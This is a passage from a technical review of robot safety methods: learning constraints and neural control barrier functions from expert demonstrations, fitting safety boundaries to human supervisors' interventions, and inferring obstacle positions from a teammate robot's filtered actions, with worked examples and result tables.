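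For the braking cars, the intersection is the BRT of the car with the best brakes. Demonstrations from the other two cars do not reduce it, and at 4 m/s it still extends 2 m in front of the wall. Whenever the BRTs are nested, the intersection is the most agile robot's BRT. An engineer with a limited budget should then collect demonstrations from a robot at least as agile as any that will use the constraint. The learned constraint need not equal the failure set, because a BRT that lies inside the new robot's own excludes only states from which that robot could not avoid failure anyway. Demonstrations from robots with different strengths can reduce the intersection further. The car that stops well and the car that steers well can each avoid failure from some states where the other cannot, so the intersection of their BRTs can be smaller than either one.

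Yue and colleagues describe earlier work in inverse reinforcement learning in which Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) learned a reward shared by several experts with different dynamics. Their results require the dynamics to be sufficiently different, in a precise mathematical sense, which fits the observation that several similar cars add little.

Taking the minimum also changes the error rates. Suppose five networks each independently forbid 20% of the safe states and miss 2% of the failure states. Their intersection forbids only 0.03% of the safe states, since all five networks must wrongly forbid the same state. But it misses almost 10% of the failure states, because a failure state is left out if any one network misses it. The method makes the constraint less conservative but also less safe, so an engineer would have to make each network much less likely to miss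 a failure state before combining them.

The other proposal is to learn the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. A driver with worn brakes can still approach the wall at walking pace, so the recordings may include every distance from the wall, though not every combination of distance and speed. If the learned constraint can depend only on distance, it can't single out 5 m at 4 m/s, and the algorithm can forbid only distances at or beyond the wall, which make up the failure set. This requires demonstrations that include such slow approaches, and Qadri and colleagues add that the new robot must be able to match the expert's behaviour in terms of the chosen features.

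Choosing the features requires some knowledge of the rule. Distance alone works for a wall but could not represent a speed limit, and an off-road vehicle's rollover risk may depend on slope and speed together. If the engineer includes speed, part of the BRT can enter the learned constraint again, but without it the algorithm may miss a real rule about speed.

Besides the neural method described earlier, Zhang and colleagues have a method that accounts for the dynamics explicitly when the form of the constraint is known. The constraint is given by a formula with unknown parameters, such as the position of a line. Using the same learned dynamics, they solve a mixed-integer program to find the parameters for which the recordings come closest to satisfying the conditions for an optimal trajectory. These conditions link each moment to the next through the dynamics, so early braking can be explained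 by a wall that the car reaches several seconds later.

The result depends on the accuracy of the learned dynamics, and Zhang and colleagues analyse how errors in them affect the recovered constraint. In the braking car example, if an observer believes the car can brake at 4 m/s² when it can manage only 1 m/s², the driver appears to start braking 6 m too early. The observer may then infer an obstacle or a speed rule that does not exist, and the recovered constraint would include the effect of the worn brakes.

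## Turning a learned constraint into a control barrier function

A safety filter could use a learned constraint directly by simulating each proposed action one step ahead and rejecting it if the next state scores above a threshold. A barrier filter intervenes earlier, but its quadratic program needs a function B with a useful gradient, which a classifier that jumps from −1 to 1 at the boundary does not provide. Yang and Sibai therefore use ICL only to label states, then train a second neural network on those labels as the CBF.

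This training needs unsafe examples because a network that outputs 1 everywhere would fit any set of safe states, and a filter based on it would never intervene. Good demonstrations contain no unsafe states, so the unsafe labels must come from elsewhere. Earlier methods use nearly the same loss function as Yang and Sibai's method and differ from it mainly in how they obtain these labels.

### The three terms of the loss

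The loss is a weighted sum of three penalties. Here [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise, and each ε is a small safety margin:

- **Safe states:** [ε_safe − B(s)]⁺, summed over the states labelled safe
- **Unsafe states:** [ε_unsafe + B(s)]⁺, summed over the states labelled unsafe
- **Ascent:** [ε_ascent − (∇B(s)·(f(s) + g(s)u) + αB(s))]⁺, summed over pairs of a safe state s and an action u that leads to another safe state

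The first two penalties push B above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones. The ascent penalty applies when a recorded action breaks the CBF condition.

For example, take the braking car's barrier B = x − v²/8 with α = 1. If the car holds a speed of 4 m/s at 5 m from the wall, B is 3 and falls by 4 per second. The expression in the inner brackets is −4 + 3 = −1, so a filter would override the driver, although the car can still stop easily. The ascent penalty is 1 + ε_ascent, and training reduces it by reshaping B until the filter accepts the action, which makes the filter less conservative. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) explains that using every recorded safe action makes the set of permitted actions as large as the data allow.

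The penalty is incomplete at the states where the filter matters most. If the nominal controller drives the robot straight into an obstacle, the data contain no action that avoids the collision from the last safe state, and the loss does not check whether such an action exists.

### Unsafe labels from safe demonstrations

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) draw a small ball around each demonstrated state and take the union of the balls as the region the data cover. They then sample points from a thin layer around this region and label them all unsafe, which forces the learned safe set to end inside the region.

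Robey and colleagues prove that the result is a valid CBF within the region if the samples are dense enough for the steepness of B. For example, if B is at most −0.3 at every sampled point in the layer, it is negative everywhere within 0.3/L of those points, where L is its steepest slope nearby. In a two-dimensional test, every point in the layer was within 0.033 of a sample, so the slope had to stay below 9. They confirmed that the trained function met this limit and similar ones for the safe states and the ascent condition.

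The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the spacing of 1/60 used for the safe states, a region one unit wide needs about 3,600 points in two dimensions and 47 billion in six. For a six-dimensional problem with two aircraft, the unsafe samples came from positions where the aircraft were closer than 1.1 times the required separation. Choosing samples this way is practical only when the separation rule is already known.

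The method also treats the edge of the data as the boundary of the safe set. In the two-dimensional test, the true rule was that neither coordinate could exceed 1. The expert circled the origin at a radius of about 0.3, and the learned safe set was a ring between radii of 0.23 and 0.4. The method therefore classified the origin as unsafe, although it is one unit from either limit. Robey and colleagues call such unsafe samples artificial and show how to leave them out when the learned safe set completely encloses a region. A robot in that region would have to cross the safe set to reach a real failure, and the filter would stop it there. This requires knowing that the enclosed region contains no failures.

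*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) looks for the edge among the demonstrated states instead of sampling a layer. Its method, ROCBF, lists the k nearest neighbours of each state and counts how many lists each state appears on. States at the edge of the data usually appear on fewer lists than states in the middle, so ROCBF relabels the states with low counts as unsafe. For a simulated car that had to keep to its lane, Lindemann and colleagues set k to 200 and chose a cut-off that relabelled 40% of the expert's states.

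All of these relabelled states were safe, so the method makes the filter conservative by design. The method can also wrongly treat a sparsely visited area in the middle of the data as an edge. When Yang and Sibai applied it to a pendulum, it labelled states near the goal as unsafe.

Castañeda and colleagues train their in-distribution barrier function (iDBF) on safety labels derived from actions. They first train a network to imitate the demonstrator, which gives a probability density for each action in each state. They then sample random actions at the demonstrated states, select those with a density below a threshold, simulate each for one time step, and label the resulting states unsafe.

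An unusual action often leads to a safe state. If a robot moves 0.1 units per step and the demonstrations are dense, an unusual step to the left may end beside a state from another demonstration. The network then receives both "safe" and "unsafe" labels for almost the same place. Yang and Sibai found this overlap in their low-dimensional tests but expect it to matter less in high-dimensional ones. Castañeda and colleagues designed the method for robots that navigate by camera, and it worked much better there. In their driving simulation, the car spent 81% of the time in collision without a filter and 1.6% with the method's filter.

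### Labels from the nominal controller's mistakes

Yang and Sibai add a source of evidence that the other methods ignore, the nominal controller. If this controller would enter a region and the expert who otherwise follows it does not, the region is probably unsafe. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Simulate the nominal controller from random starting states, without a filter.
2. Label each visited state unsafe if its constraint score c(s) is at least δ, and safe otherwise.
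3. Train the CBF on these labels.
4. Simulate the nominal controller again, with the CBF filtering its actions.
5. Train c to output 1 on the states from the filtered runs and −1 on the expert's states.

The score starts at zero everywhere, so with a positive δ, every state counts as safe in the first round and the filter does nothing. The nominal controller drives through the obstacle while the expert goes around it, so step 5 raises c inside the obstacle. In the next round, the filter keeps the robot out of the obstacle, and the algorithm uses any remaining differences from the expert's runs to update the constraint again. The algorithm stops after a set number of rounds, once it has trained the CBF for the last time.

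The loop follows the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, but it uses the filtered nominal controller in place of the policy that their inner loop trains by reinforcement learning. Solving a quadratic program takes much less computation than solving a reinforcement learning problem. The reason to trust the labels is a theorem by Qadri and colleagues, which implies that an ideal constraint marks the whole BRT and therefore accounts for the robot's momentum.

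Step 1 leaves out the filter because a well-trained filter would keep the robot from producing the unsafe examples needed to train the CBF. Yang and Sibai also tried training the final CBF on the filtered runs from all previous rounds. In their simplest test, this raised the collision rate from zero to 2.2% and lowered the success rate from 80.6% to 78.6%.

### Results on four simulated systems

The first system was a single integrator, a point robot that had to cross a square with a round obstacle in the middle. This robot can change its velocity instantly, so its BRT equals the failure set. The second system was a pendulum that had to stay within a small box of angles and angular velocities. The third was a Dubins car with a fixed speed of 1, which had to steer around a square obstacle because it could not stop. The last was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables.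 It started about 2 units above the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees, and had to right itself and climb to a goal without hitting the ground.

The table gives the collision rate followed by the success rate. "True labels" refers to a neural CBF trained on the same states but with labels from the CBF that produced the demonstrations.

| System | ROCBF | ICL-trained CBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
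| Single integrator | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The iDBF filter collided in 2.8% of the pendulum runs and 65.7% of the quadrotor runs, and succeeded in 97.2% and 2.8% of them.

The violation rate alone is misleading on the single integrator. ROCBF never collided, but it reached the goal in fewer than one run in ten because it treated part of the region where the expert operated as unsafe. The ICL-trained filter's success rate was only 5.6 percentage points lower than with true labels. Its constraint also forbade areas far from the obstacle, where there were few demonstrations, but the robot had little need to go there.

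Even with true labels, the single integrator failed to reach its goal in 13.8% of runs. None of these runs ended in a collision, so the robot ran out of time, although the longest direct route takes less than 19 of the 30 seconds allowed. One likely cause is that the goals were almost directly behind the obstacle. A barrier filter removes the part of the motion that points into the obstacle, which leaves little motion when the goal is straight behind it.

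The pendulum is a weaker test of the filters because the task is easy. Based on the published equations, the nominal controller alone would keep the pendulum in the box from roughly nine out of ten starting states. The true labels are also stricter than the task requires, because they come from a hand-designed CBF whose safe set is an ellipse covering less than half of the box.

Yang and Sibai summarise the results as comparable to those with true labels. This is fair for the first two systems and roughly fair for the Dubins car, but not for the quadrotor, where the ICL-trained filter collided 11 times as often as the one with true labels. That difference is far larger than the reported variation of 6.6 percentage points. They mention the 20.8-point drop in the quadrotor's success rate but not the rise in collisions, which matters more for a safety filter.

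The comparison with ROCBF and iDBF is also uneven because neither uses the nominal controller to find unsafe states. The results show that this extra information is valuable, but not that ICL would produce better labels from the same information.

### A shortcut that doubles the quadrotor's collisions

The ICL results in the table come from a faster version of the algorithm, which trains the CBF only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the program simulates each action on a grid of possible actions for one time step. It discards those that lead to a state with a score of δ or more, then picks the remaining action closest to the nominal one.

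| System and version | Collisions | Success | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator, full algorithm | 0% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Single integrator, shortcut | 0% | 80.6% | 38% |
| Quadrotor, full algorithm | 9.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Quadrotor, shortcut | 17.1% | 77.2% | 80% |

The shortcut saves most of the training time for the single integrator with almost no loss, but for the quadrotor it saves only a fifth of the time and nearly doubles the collision rate. Yang and Sibai suggest that the quadrotor needs finer control than the grid provides, and they consider the loss potentially acceptable for systems with few dimensions. The shortcut seems a poor choice for the quadrotor, since training happens once and the filter may then run for years.

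The full algorithm closes half of the 15.6-point gap in collisions between the shortcut and the true labels, but the quadrotor still collides six times as often as it does with the true-label filter. Yang and Sibai compared the methods' labels only for the pendulum, and only by eye, so it is unclear which labelling errors cause the remaining quadrotor collisions.

They also tested the grid search as a filter without a CBF. On the quadrotor, it collided in 32.1% of runs. A grid with nine times as many actions reduced this to 24.2%, but took about seven times as long to run as the CBF filter. The CBF was safer than the constraint used to label its training data, probably because it starts correcting the quadrotor's course well before the boundary, whereas a one-step check intervenes only when the next state would be unsafe. Correcting early leaves some room for error if the learned boundary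 is slightly too close to the real one.

### The labelling threshold

The threshold δ determines how conservative the filter is. The squared-error formula for the constraint network implies that a state counts as unsafe when the filtered controller visits it more than (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times as often as the expert does.

| Threshold δ | Visits needed for an unsafe label | Systems that used it |
|---|---|---|
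| 0.3 | 1.9 times the expert's | Inverted pendulum |
| 0.4 | 2.3 times the expert's | Dubins car |
| 0.6 | 4 times the expert's | Single integrator, quadrotor |

These ratios hold for a perfectly trained network and equal numbers of states from both sources. A low threshold forbids states that the expert only visits less often, and a high one allows states that the expert almost always avoids. The effect builds up over the rounds because the labels shape the filter, which determines the states the constraint network receives next.

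Yang and Sibai call the method highly sensitive to the choice of δ. When they varied δ for the single integrator and the Dubins car, poor values made the filter noticeably worse. They recommend trying values between 0 and 1 on validation data. They report that 0.6 consistently gave strong results, although they chose lower values for two of the four systems.

Validation is difficult in the method's intended setting, where nobody has specified the failure set, because choosing δ by its collision rate requires someone to recognise failures. People may recognise failures that they cannot define, such as tailgating, and could judge a sample of filtered runs. Otherwise, an engineer could choose the δ whose runs most resemble held-out demonstrations, but this would favour imitation of the expert and might not reveal rare collisions.

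### Known dynamics and a known nominal controller

The method requires a model of the robot's dynamics, which the simulator, the ascent penalty and the filter all use. It also requires the nominal controller that the expert follows whenever it is safe to do so. If the expert departs from that controller for a reason other than safety, such as braking gently for comfort, the method will treat the departure as a response to danger.

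The experiments avoid this problem because the demonstrations came from the nominal controller plus a CBF filter, which is what the algorithm assumes. Yang and Sibai designed the CBFs for the single integrator and the pendulum by hand, and trained those for the other two systems with an existing method. They note that a human could provide the demonstrations instead, but they did not test this.

Two later methods relax some of these requirements. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) learn both the dynamics and the nominal controller from data. They simulate several emergency manoeuvres from each state and label the state safe only if at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision. On 200 simulated racing layouts, their filter reduced unsafe runs from 12 to zero without lowering the success rate. Their labels account for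 speed and braking, as a BRT does, but what counts as a collision must be specified in the simulator.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, train a barrier and an imitating policy together, without a nominal controller or the expert's actions. They treat all of the expert's states as safe and all of the learner's as unsafe, which they call a simplifying assumption. The assumption is wrong once the learner behaves well, and the method then depends on the smoothness imposed on the barrier to limit the effect of the false labels.

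### What a trained barrier cannot guarantee

A neural CBF, like other networks trained on sampled states, usually has no guarantee between the samples. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge this for their filter, and the same applies to the ICL-trained CBF. The proofs by Robey, Lindemann and their colleagues cover the states between samples by bounding how fast B can change. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) note in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that these proofs assume the data cover the whole region where the robot will operate.

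A filter also changes which states the robot visits, so the robot may reach states that were rare in the filter's training data. Tabbara and Sibai describe a common remedy of retraining the filter on runs made with the filter active, until the states visited match those in the training data. Once they match, statistical bounds on the filter's errors become possible. The ICL-trained CBF does not meet this condition because its final training data come from the unfiltered controller.

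Researchers can check a neural CBF after training. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) requires that the region where B is non-negative contain no failures and that permitted actions be able to keep the robot inside it. A ReLU network is made of many flat pieces, which a program can check one by one, but there are so many near the boundary that this takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Gao and Qin (2024), in *SEEV*, reduce the computation by training networks with fewer pieces there. The method in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) can also prove that a barrier is faulty. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, instead build the guarantee into the training, using sampled one-step movements and a limit on how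 abruptly the dynamics can change.

If the dynamics are known, an engineer could use such tools to check whether the ICL-trained CBF can keep the robot inside its learned safe set. To check that this set contains no failures, the engineer would need the failure set, which the method assumes nobody can write down. The engineer could instead compare B with the learned constraint, but this test would miss any dangerous state that the constraint labels safe.

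## Constraints inferred from interventions by human supervisors and robot teammates

Demonstrations contain only states that the expert accepted, but when a supervisor intervenes by taking over a robot's controls, the robot has just reached a state that the supervisor would not let it continue from. How early the supervisor intervenes also depends on what they believe the robot can do, and that belief may be wrong.

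McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, learn a supervisor's boundary from the supervisor's interventions and keep the robots within it, even though the robots could safely go further. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, have one robot infer an obstacle's position from how a safety filter changed another robot's action.

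### A supervisor with a wrong model of the robot

McPherson and colleagues consider one person supervising a team of robots, such as a delivery fleet. Each robot has a switching filter that steers it away from every obstacle it detects. If a robot misses an obstacle, the supervisor has to intervene.

The supervisor is modeled as another switching filter that uses an inaccurate model of the robot's dynamics. This approach draws on cognitive science research suggesting that people predict physical scenes by running a noisy simulation in their heads. The supervisor's safety value function V_S solves the same Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation as the robot's V, but with the dynamics that the supervisor imagines. The supervisor intervenes when V_S drops to μ, their preferred safety margin. Random noise with variance σ² shifts this threshold at each judgement to account for misjudged distances and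 uneven reaction times.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 4 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s², but its supervisor believes it can brake at only 2 m/s². Even with no extra margin, the supervisor takes over 4 m from the wall, although the car's filter would have braked at 2 m and stopped it in time. McPherson and colleagues call this takeover a false positive, because the robot had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

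### Estimating the boundary from interventions

The algorithm has to work out μ, σ² and the imagined dynamics from the states x₁ to x_p in which the supervisor intervened. For any candidate value function V, let v_j = V(x_j). If the candidate is right, these values are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the logarithm of their likelihood is

log L = −(p/2) log(2πσ²) − Σ(v_j − μ)² / (2σ²).

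Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives Σ(v_j − μ) = 0, and doing the same for σ² gives pσ² = Σ(v_j − μ)². The most likely level and variance are therefore the mean and variance of the observed values:

μ̂ = (1/p) Σ v_j,  σ̂² = (1/p) Σ(v_j − μ̂)².

Substituting them back leaves log L = −(p/2)(log(2πσ̂²) + 1), which grows as σ̂² shrinks, so the best candidate gives the interventions the most similar values.

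Each change to the imagined dynamics requires solving the reachability problem again, so McPherson and colleagues compute a library of value functions in advance and pick the most likely one. The library covers Dubins cars with different maximum turning rates, and a lower maximum rate gives a larger BRT. For one participant in their study, the algorithm chose a maximum turning rate of 0.75, while the simulated cars' true maximum was 1.

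The braking car shows how the choice works. Suppose a supervisor takes over three times, and the library contains three braking strengths:

| Speed | Distance at takeover | V, brakes of 4 m/s² | V, brakes of 2 m/s² | V, brakes of 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.40 m | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 3 m/s | 2.75 m | 1.63 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| 4 m/s | 4.60 m | 2.60 | 0.60 | −3.40 |
| Mean | | 1.71 | 0.50 | −1.92 |
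| Standard deviation | | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.15 |

The values vary least for braking at 2 m/s², so the algorithm infers that this supervisor imagines the robot braking at that rate and wants half a metre to spare. The algorithm needs interventions at different speeds. At a single speed, changing the assumed braking rate shifts all the values by the same amount, so their spread stays the same and every candidate fits equally well.

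The comparison also favours value functions that change slowly from state to state. Halving a function and its level would describe the same supervisor, but it would also halve the spread and raise the likelihood. All functions in the library measure distance to the obstacle in the same way, which limits this effect, but functions for different turning rates can still differ in steepness.

Copying a supervisor who overestimates the robot's abilities would be dangerous, so McPherson and colleagues describe a prior that excludes any value function whose unsafe set does not contain the robot's true BRT. For the car, this removes every candidate that assumes braking stronger than 4 m/s². The prior also excludes negative levels, so the algorithm uses zero if the mean of the values is negative.

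The robot's filter then applies the best avoiding action at level μ̂ of the learned function. The robot can always carry out this action because it is more agile than the supervisor believes and can copy any manoeuvre of the robot the supervisor imagines. Qadri and colleagues showed that a constraint learned from demonstrations can be the BRT of the demonstrating robot. Here, the learned set is the BRT of the imagined robot, with a margin added.

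### A user study with three boundaries

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 and analysed the results of 11. They excluded anyone whose learned boundary was less cautious than the true one, instead of restricting the library with the prior. The robots were simulated Dubins cars with a fixed speed of 3.

Participants first drove a car with the keyboard for one minute to get a sense of how it moved. They then watched scenes in which a car headed for an obstacle, and chose when to intervene. The algorithm fitted a safe set to each person's choices, using a library of turning rates between 0 and 3.

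In the main task, participants supervised teams of cars driving back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. A car had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle it approached, in which case the participant had to remove the obstacle before the car hit it. The team earned points for each completed trip and lost points for each crash. Removing an obstacle took away half as many points as a crash and made a new one appear elsewhere, so clearing the whole screen was not a useful strategy.

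Each participant compared three teams. The standard team used the true BRT, and the learned team used the boundary fitted to that participant. The conservative team used the true dynamics but doubled the effective size of every obstacle.

| Boundary | Earlier interventions inside the safe set | Predicted false positives | Observed false positives | Average per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 100% | 12.54 |
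| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55% | 58% | 7.31 |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 37% | 4.68 |

The percentages are relative to the standard team. The predictions come from the scenes that participants watched before the main task. If a person intervened at a state inside a team's safe set, that team's cars would drive through the state without reacting, and the person would probably intervene again. By this count, about 90% of the interventions came before the standard filter needed to act. The figure of 220 for the learned boundary follows from the model, because the filter acts at the mean level and half of the interventions should lie on each side of it.

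Compared with the standard boundary, the learned boundary reduced false positives by 42% (p = 0.0328) and the conservative boundary reduced them by 63% (p < 0.01). The difference between the learned and conservative boundaries was not significant. The study therefore supports avoiding obstacles earlier than necessary, but it does not show that fitting the boundary to each person works better than keeping a larger distance from every obstacle.

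The learned team took shorter detours than the conservative team for nine of the 11 participants, so McPherson and colleagues expected people to prefer it. Preference ratings did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.8), and the learned team did not earn significantly more trust than the standard team (p = 0.21). There was also no conclusive evidence that fewer false positives improved team performance. The researchers suggest that participants cared more about being able to read the cars' behaviour than about short routes. Three of the learned boundaries resembled the standard one, three resembled the conservative one, and the other five produced gradual turns that began early.

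The study also tested a mild form of the method, since acting at μ̂ leaves half of the person's intervention states inside the robots' safe set. McPherson and colleagues calculate that acting at μ̂ + 2σ̂ would avoid over 97% of them. For the supervisor of the braking car, this would raise the margin from 0.50 m to 0.66 m. This filter might cause fewer false positives than the conservative filter, but its detours would be longer than those in the study.

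### Why the robot gives up some efficiency

The learned filter is deliberately conservative, because a late manoeuvre wastes the supervisor's attention. In the braking example, a robot moving at 4 m/s starts to brake 4.5 m from the wall, when 2 m would be enough.

Until a robot turns, a supervisor cannot tell whether it will turn late or has missed the obstacle. If the robots detect 80% of obstacles but turn only after crossing the supervisor's boundary, a supervisor who always steps in at the boundary will do so needlessly four times out of five. If the robots instead turn before the boundary whenever they detect an obstacle, only a robot that missed one will cross the boundary. McPherson and colleagues prove that a noiseless supervisor then never steps in needlessly, provided the robots use the supervisor's exact safe set.

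Two small studies of robots that meet people in corridors and factories also favour early avoidance. In a pilot study with ten people, *Look Further* (2026) reports that abrupt avoidance at 2 m or 4 m made a robot seem less safe. Participants preferred the robot to move to the side of the corridor, but they found it uncomfortably close if it started at 6 m, and some found it confusing at 10 m. The designers chose 8 m. The ten participants in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) named the sideways distance and the start of the manoeuvre as the main sources of discomfort. When they drew their own trajectories, they combined the early start of the calmest profile with only a medium sideways distance. The confusion at 10 m suggests that a boundary can be too cautious for people to understand, and a filter that simply enlarges every obstacle does not account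 for this.

### Other reasons for stepping in

The estimator treats every intervention as a judgement that a particular state is dangerous, but people also step in for other reasons. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened, but interventions tended to follow a period in which the robot's expected reward had stopped rising or had fallen. A simulated supervisor based on this pattern ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people's interventions did.

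If people supervise vehicles in the same way, the estimator could place a safety boundary around spots where a robot merely got stuck. McPherson and colleagues reduced this risk by asking participants specifically to prevent crashes.

A supervisor may also know what a robot can do but doubt that it will do it. *MILE* (2025) models a person as intervening when their own action seems considerably better than the one they expect from the robot. With an estimator that can vary only the turning rate and the margin, such doubts would wrongly appear as a belief that the robot steers slowly or a wish for more space.

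Beliefs about a robot also change with experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and asked them to intervene once per tunnel, when the robot needed help. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. The statistical test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats all 108 runs as independent although each person contributed four. The pattern still fits McPherson and colleagues' model, and it implies that a boundary learned from a novice will become too cautious as that person gains experience.

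Other systems learn from interventions without modelling the supervisor's beliefs. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires a person only to end a run when it becomes unsafe. A robot can also learn a whole policy by trying to avoid interventions, but Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that this objective rarely specifies the task. Their simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground. Their method also keeps the policy close to an earlier one that contains some knowledge of the task, and the resulting policy learned to land.

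Pronovost and colleagues also note that an action may not cause an intervention itself but may lead to states where one is unavoidable. These states correspond to the backward reachable tube (BRT). McPherson and colleagues need only its boundary, because the nominal controller already pursues the task.

### Locating an obstacle from a corrected action

In Nguyen and colleagues' main example, two robots with no communication channel carry a piece of furniture to a shared goal. One knows about an obstacle that the other cannot see. The first robot has a barrier filter, and the second infers the obstacle's location from the filter's corrections.

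Let s be the robot's current position, s′ its next position, θ the centre of a round obstacle and r its radius. The barrier is h(s) = ‖s − θ‖² − r², and the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖², subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s).

This is the discrete-time version of the CBF condition. The decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the barrier's value the robot may use up in one step. The observer knows r and γ but not θ.

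If the filter changed the action because of the obstacle, the constraint must hold with equality, since otherwise the filter could have stayed closer to the nominal action. The optimality conditions also link the correction to the gradient of the barrier:

u_safe − u_nom = 2λBᵀ(s′ − θ),  with λ > 0.

The matrix B describes how the action changes the next position. If the action is a displacement, B is the identity and the correction points directly away from the obstacle's centre. In general, the observer multiplies the correction by the inverse of Bᵀ and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction d. The obstacle must lie at θ = s′ − td for some distance t > 0.

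The equality determines t. Writing e = s − s′ for the reverse of the robot's step, it becomes

t² − r² = (1 − γ)(‖e + td‖² − r²),

or, after expanding the square,

γt² − 2(1 − γ)(e·d)t − (1 − γ)‖e‖² − γr² = 0.

The first coefficient is positive and the constant term is negative, so the equation has exactly one positive solution:

t = [ (1 − γ)(e·d) + √( (1 − γ)²(e·d)² + γ(1 − γ)‖e‖² + γ²r² ) ] / γ.

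For example, a robot on a line is at position 0, with an obstacle of radius 1 centred at 3 and a decay rate of 0.5. The barrier starts at 3² − 1 = 8 and may fall no lower than 4 in one step. The nominal action would take the robot to position 1, where the barrier is 3, so the filter stops it at 0.764, where the barrier is 4.

The observer sees a backward correction, so d = −1. With e = −0.764, the equation becomes 0.5t² − 0.764t − 0.792 = 0. Its positive solution is t = 2.236, which places the obstacle at 0.764 + 2.236 = 3. The formula does not use the size of the correction. If the nominal action had been to move to position 2, the filter would still have stopped the robot at 0.764, and the inferred obstacle position would be the same.

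For constraints of other shapes, Nguyen and colleagues state that one observation is enough to identify the parameter θ locally, meaning that no nearby value explains it as well, under these conditions:

- the constraint is active, so it affects the filter's choice;
- the robot can control its position in at least as many independent directions as θ has components;
- changing θ changes the gradient of the barrier in at least as many independent ways.

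Round and elliptical obstacles always meet the last condition, so their position is unique everywhere. In the general proof, Nguyen and colleagues multiply two matrices and assume that the product keeps the required rank. The assumption holds when θ has as many components as the position, as it does for an obstacle's centre, but not for every constraint that meets the stated conditions.

### Corrections with more than one cause

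Two robots carrying furniture also have to stay a certain distance apart, and the filter may correct an action for that reason. When both constraints are active, the unknowns outnumber the equations by one. Nguyen and colleagues start from the closed-form answer and use Newton's method to find a nearby solution that fits the equations well. They prove that the method converges, but only to a stationary point of this adjusted problem, which need not be the obstacle's true position. In their tests, it found the true position from most starting guesses.

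The robots take turns demonstrating. At each step, the demonstrator acts on everything it knows, while the others use only the obstacles known to the whole team. The demonstrator keeps an extra distance from obstacles equal to the largest permitted spacing between robots, so its teammates are safe even before they have inferred anything. The proof assumes that every demonstrator already keeps this distance, although a robot has no reason to keep it from an obstacle it has not yet learned about.

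The extra distance makes the team conservative. With an obstacle of radius 1 and robots up to 2.2 apart, the demonstrator must stay at least 3.2 from the obstacle's centre. It can pass between two such obstacles only if their centres are at least 6.4 apart, whereas a single robot treated as a point could pass if they were just over 2 apart.

### Simulations and quadruped trials

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which a two-robot team crossed an area with two or three randomly placed obstacles. They compared their inference method with input matching, which searches for an obstacle position that would make the filter produce the observed action. They also compared the barrier condition with a plain distance constraint, which only requires the next position to be outside the obstacle.

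| Filter and inference method | Collisions per run | False obstacles per run | Position error | Obstacles discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, optimality conditions | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Barrier, input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 | 80% |
| Distance, optimality conditions | 5.6 | 0 | 0.002 | 19% |
| Distance, input matching | 6.7 | 0 | none found | 0% |

The type of filter affected collisions most. With the plain distance constraint, the demonstrating robot often reacted only after its teammate had hit the obstacle. A barrier filter slows the robot earlier, which gives the teammate time to infer the obstacle. Similarly, an early turn lets a human supervisor see that a robot has detected an obstacle. The inference method affected accuracy more than the filter type did, since input matching produced more than seven false obstacles per run.

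The best configuration still had a collision in a few runs. The safety theorem rules out collisions, so either its starting conditions did not hold in those runs or it failed because of the gap in its proof. In further simulations, teams of three and four robots shared their obstacles successfully. Two pairs of robots also crossed each other's path without colliding by treating each other as moving obstacles with a larger radius.

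The hardware trials used two Unitree Go2 quadrupeds connected by a rope. Only the rear robot had information about the obstacles. In one trial they walked around a circular object, and in the other they passed through a gap between two walls, whose edges the filter represented as circles. Both times, the front robot inferred the obstacles before reaching them, and the pair arrived at the goal without a collision.

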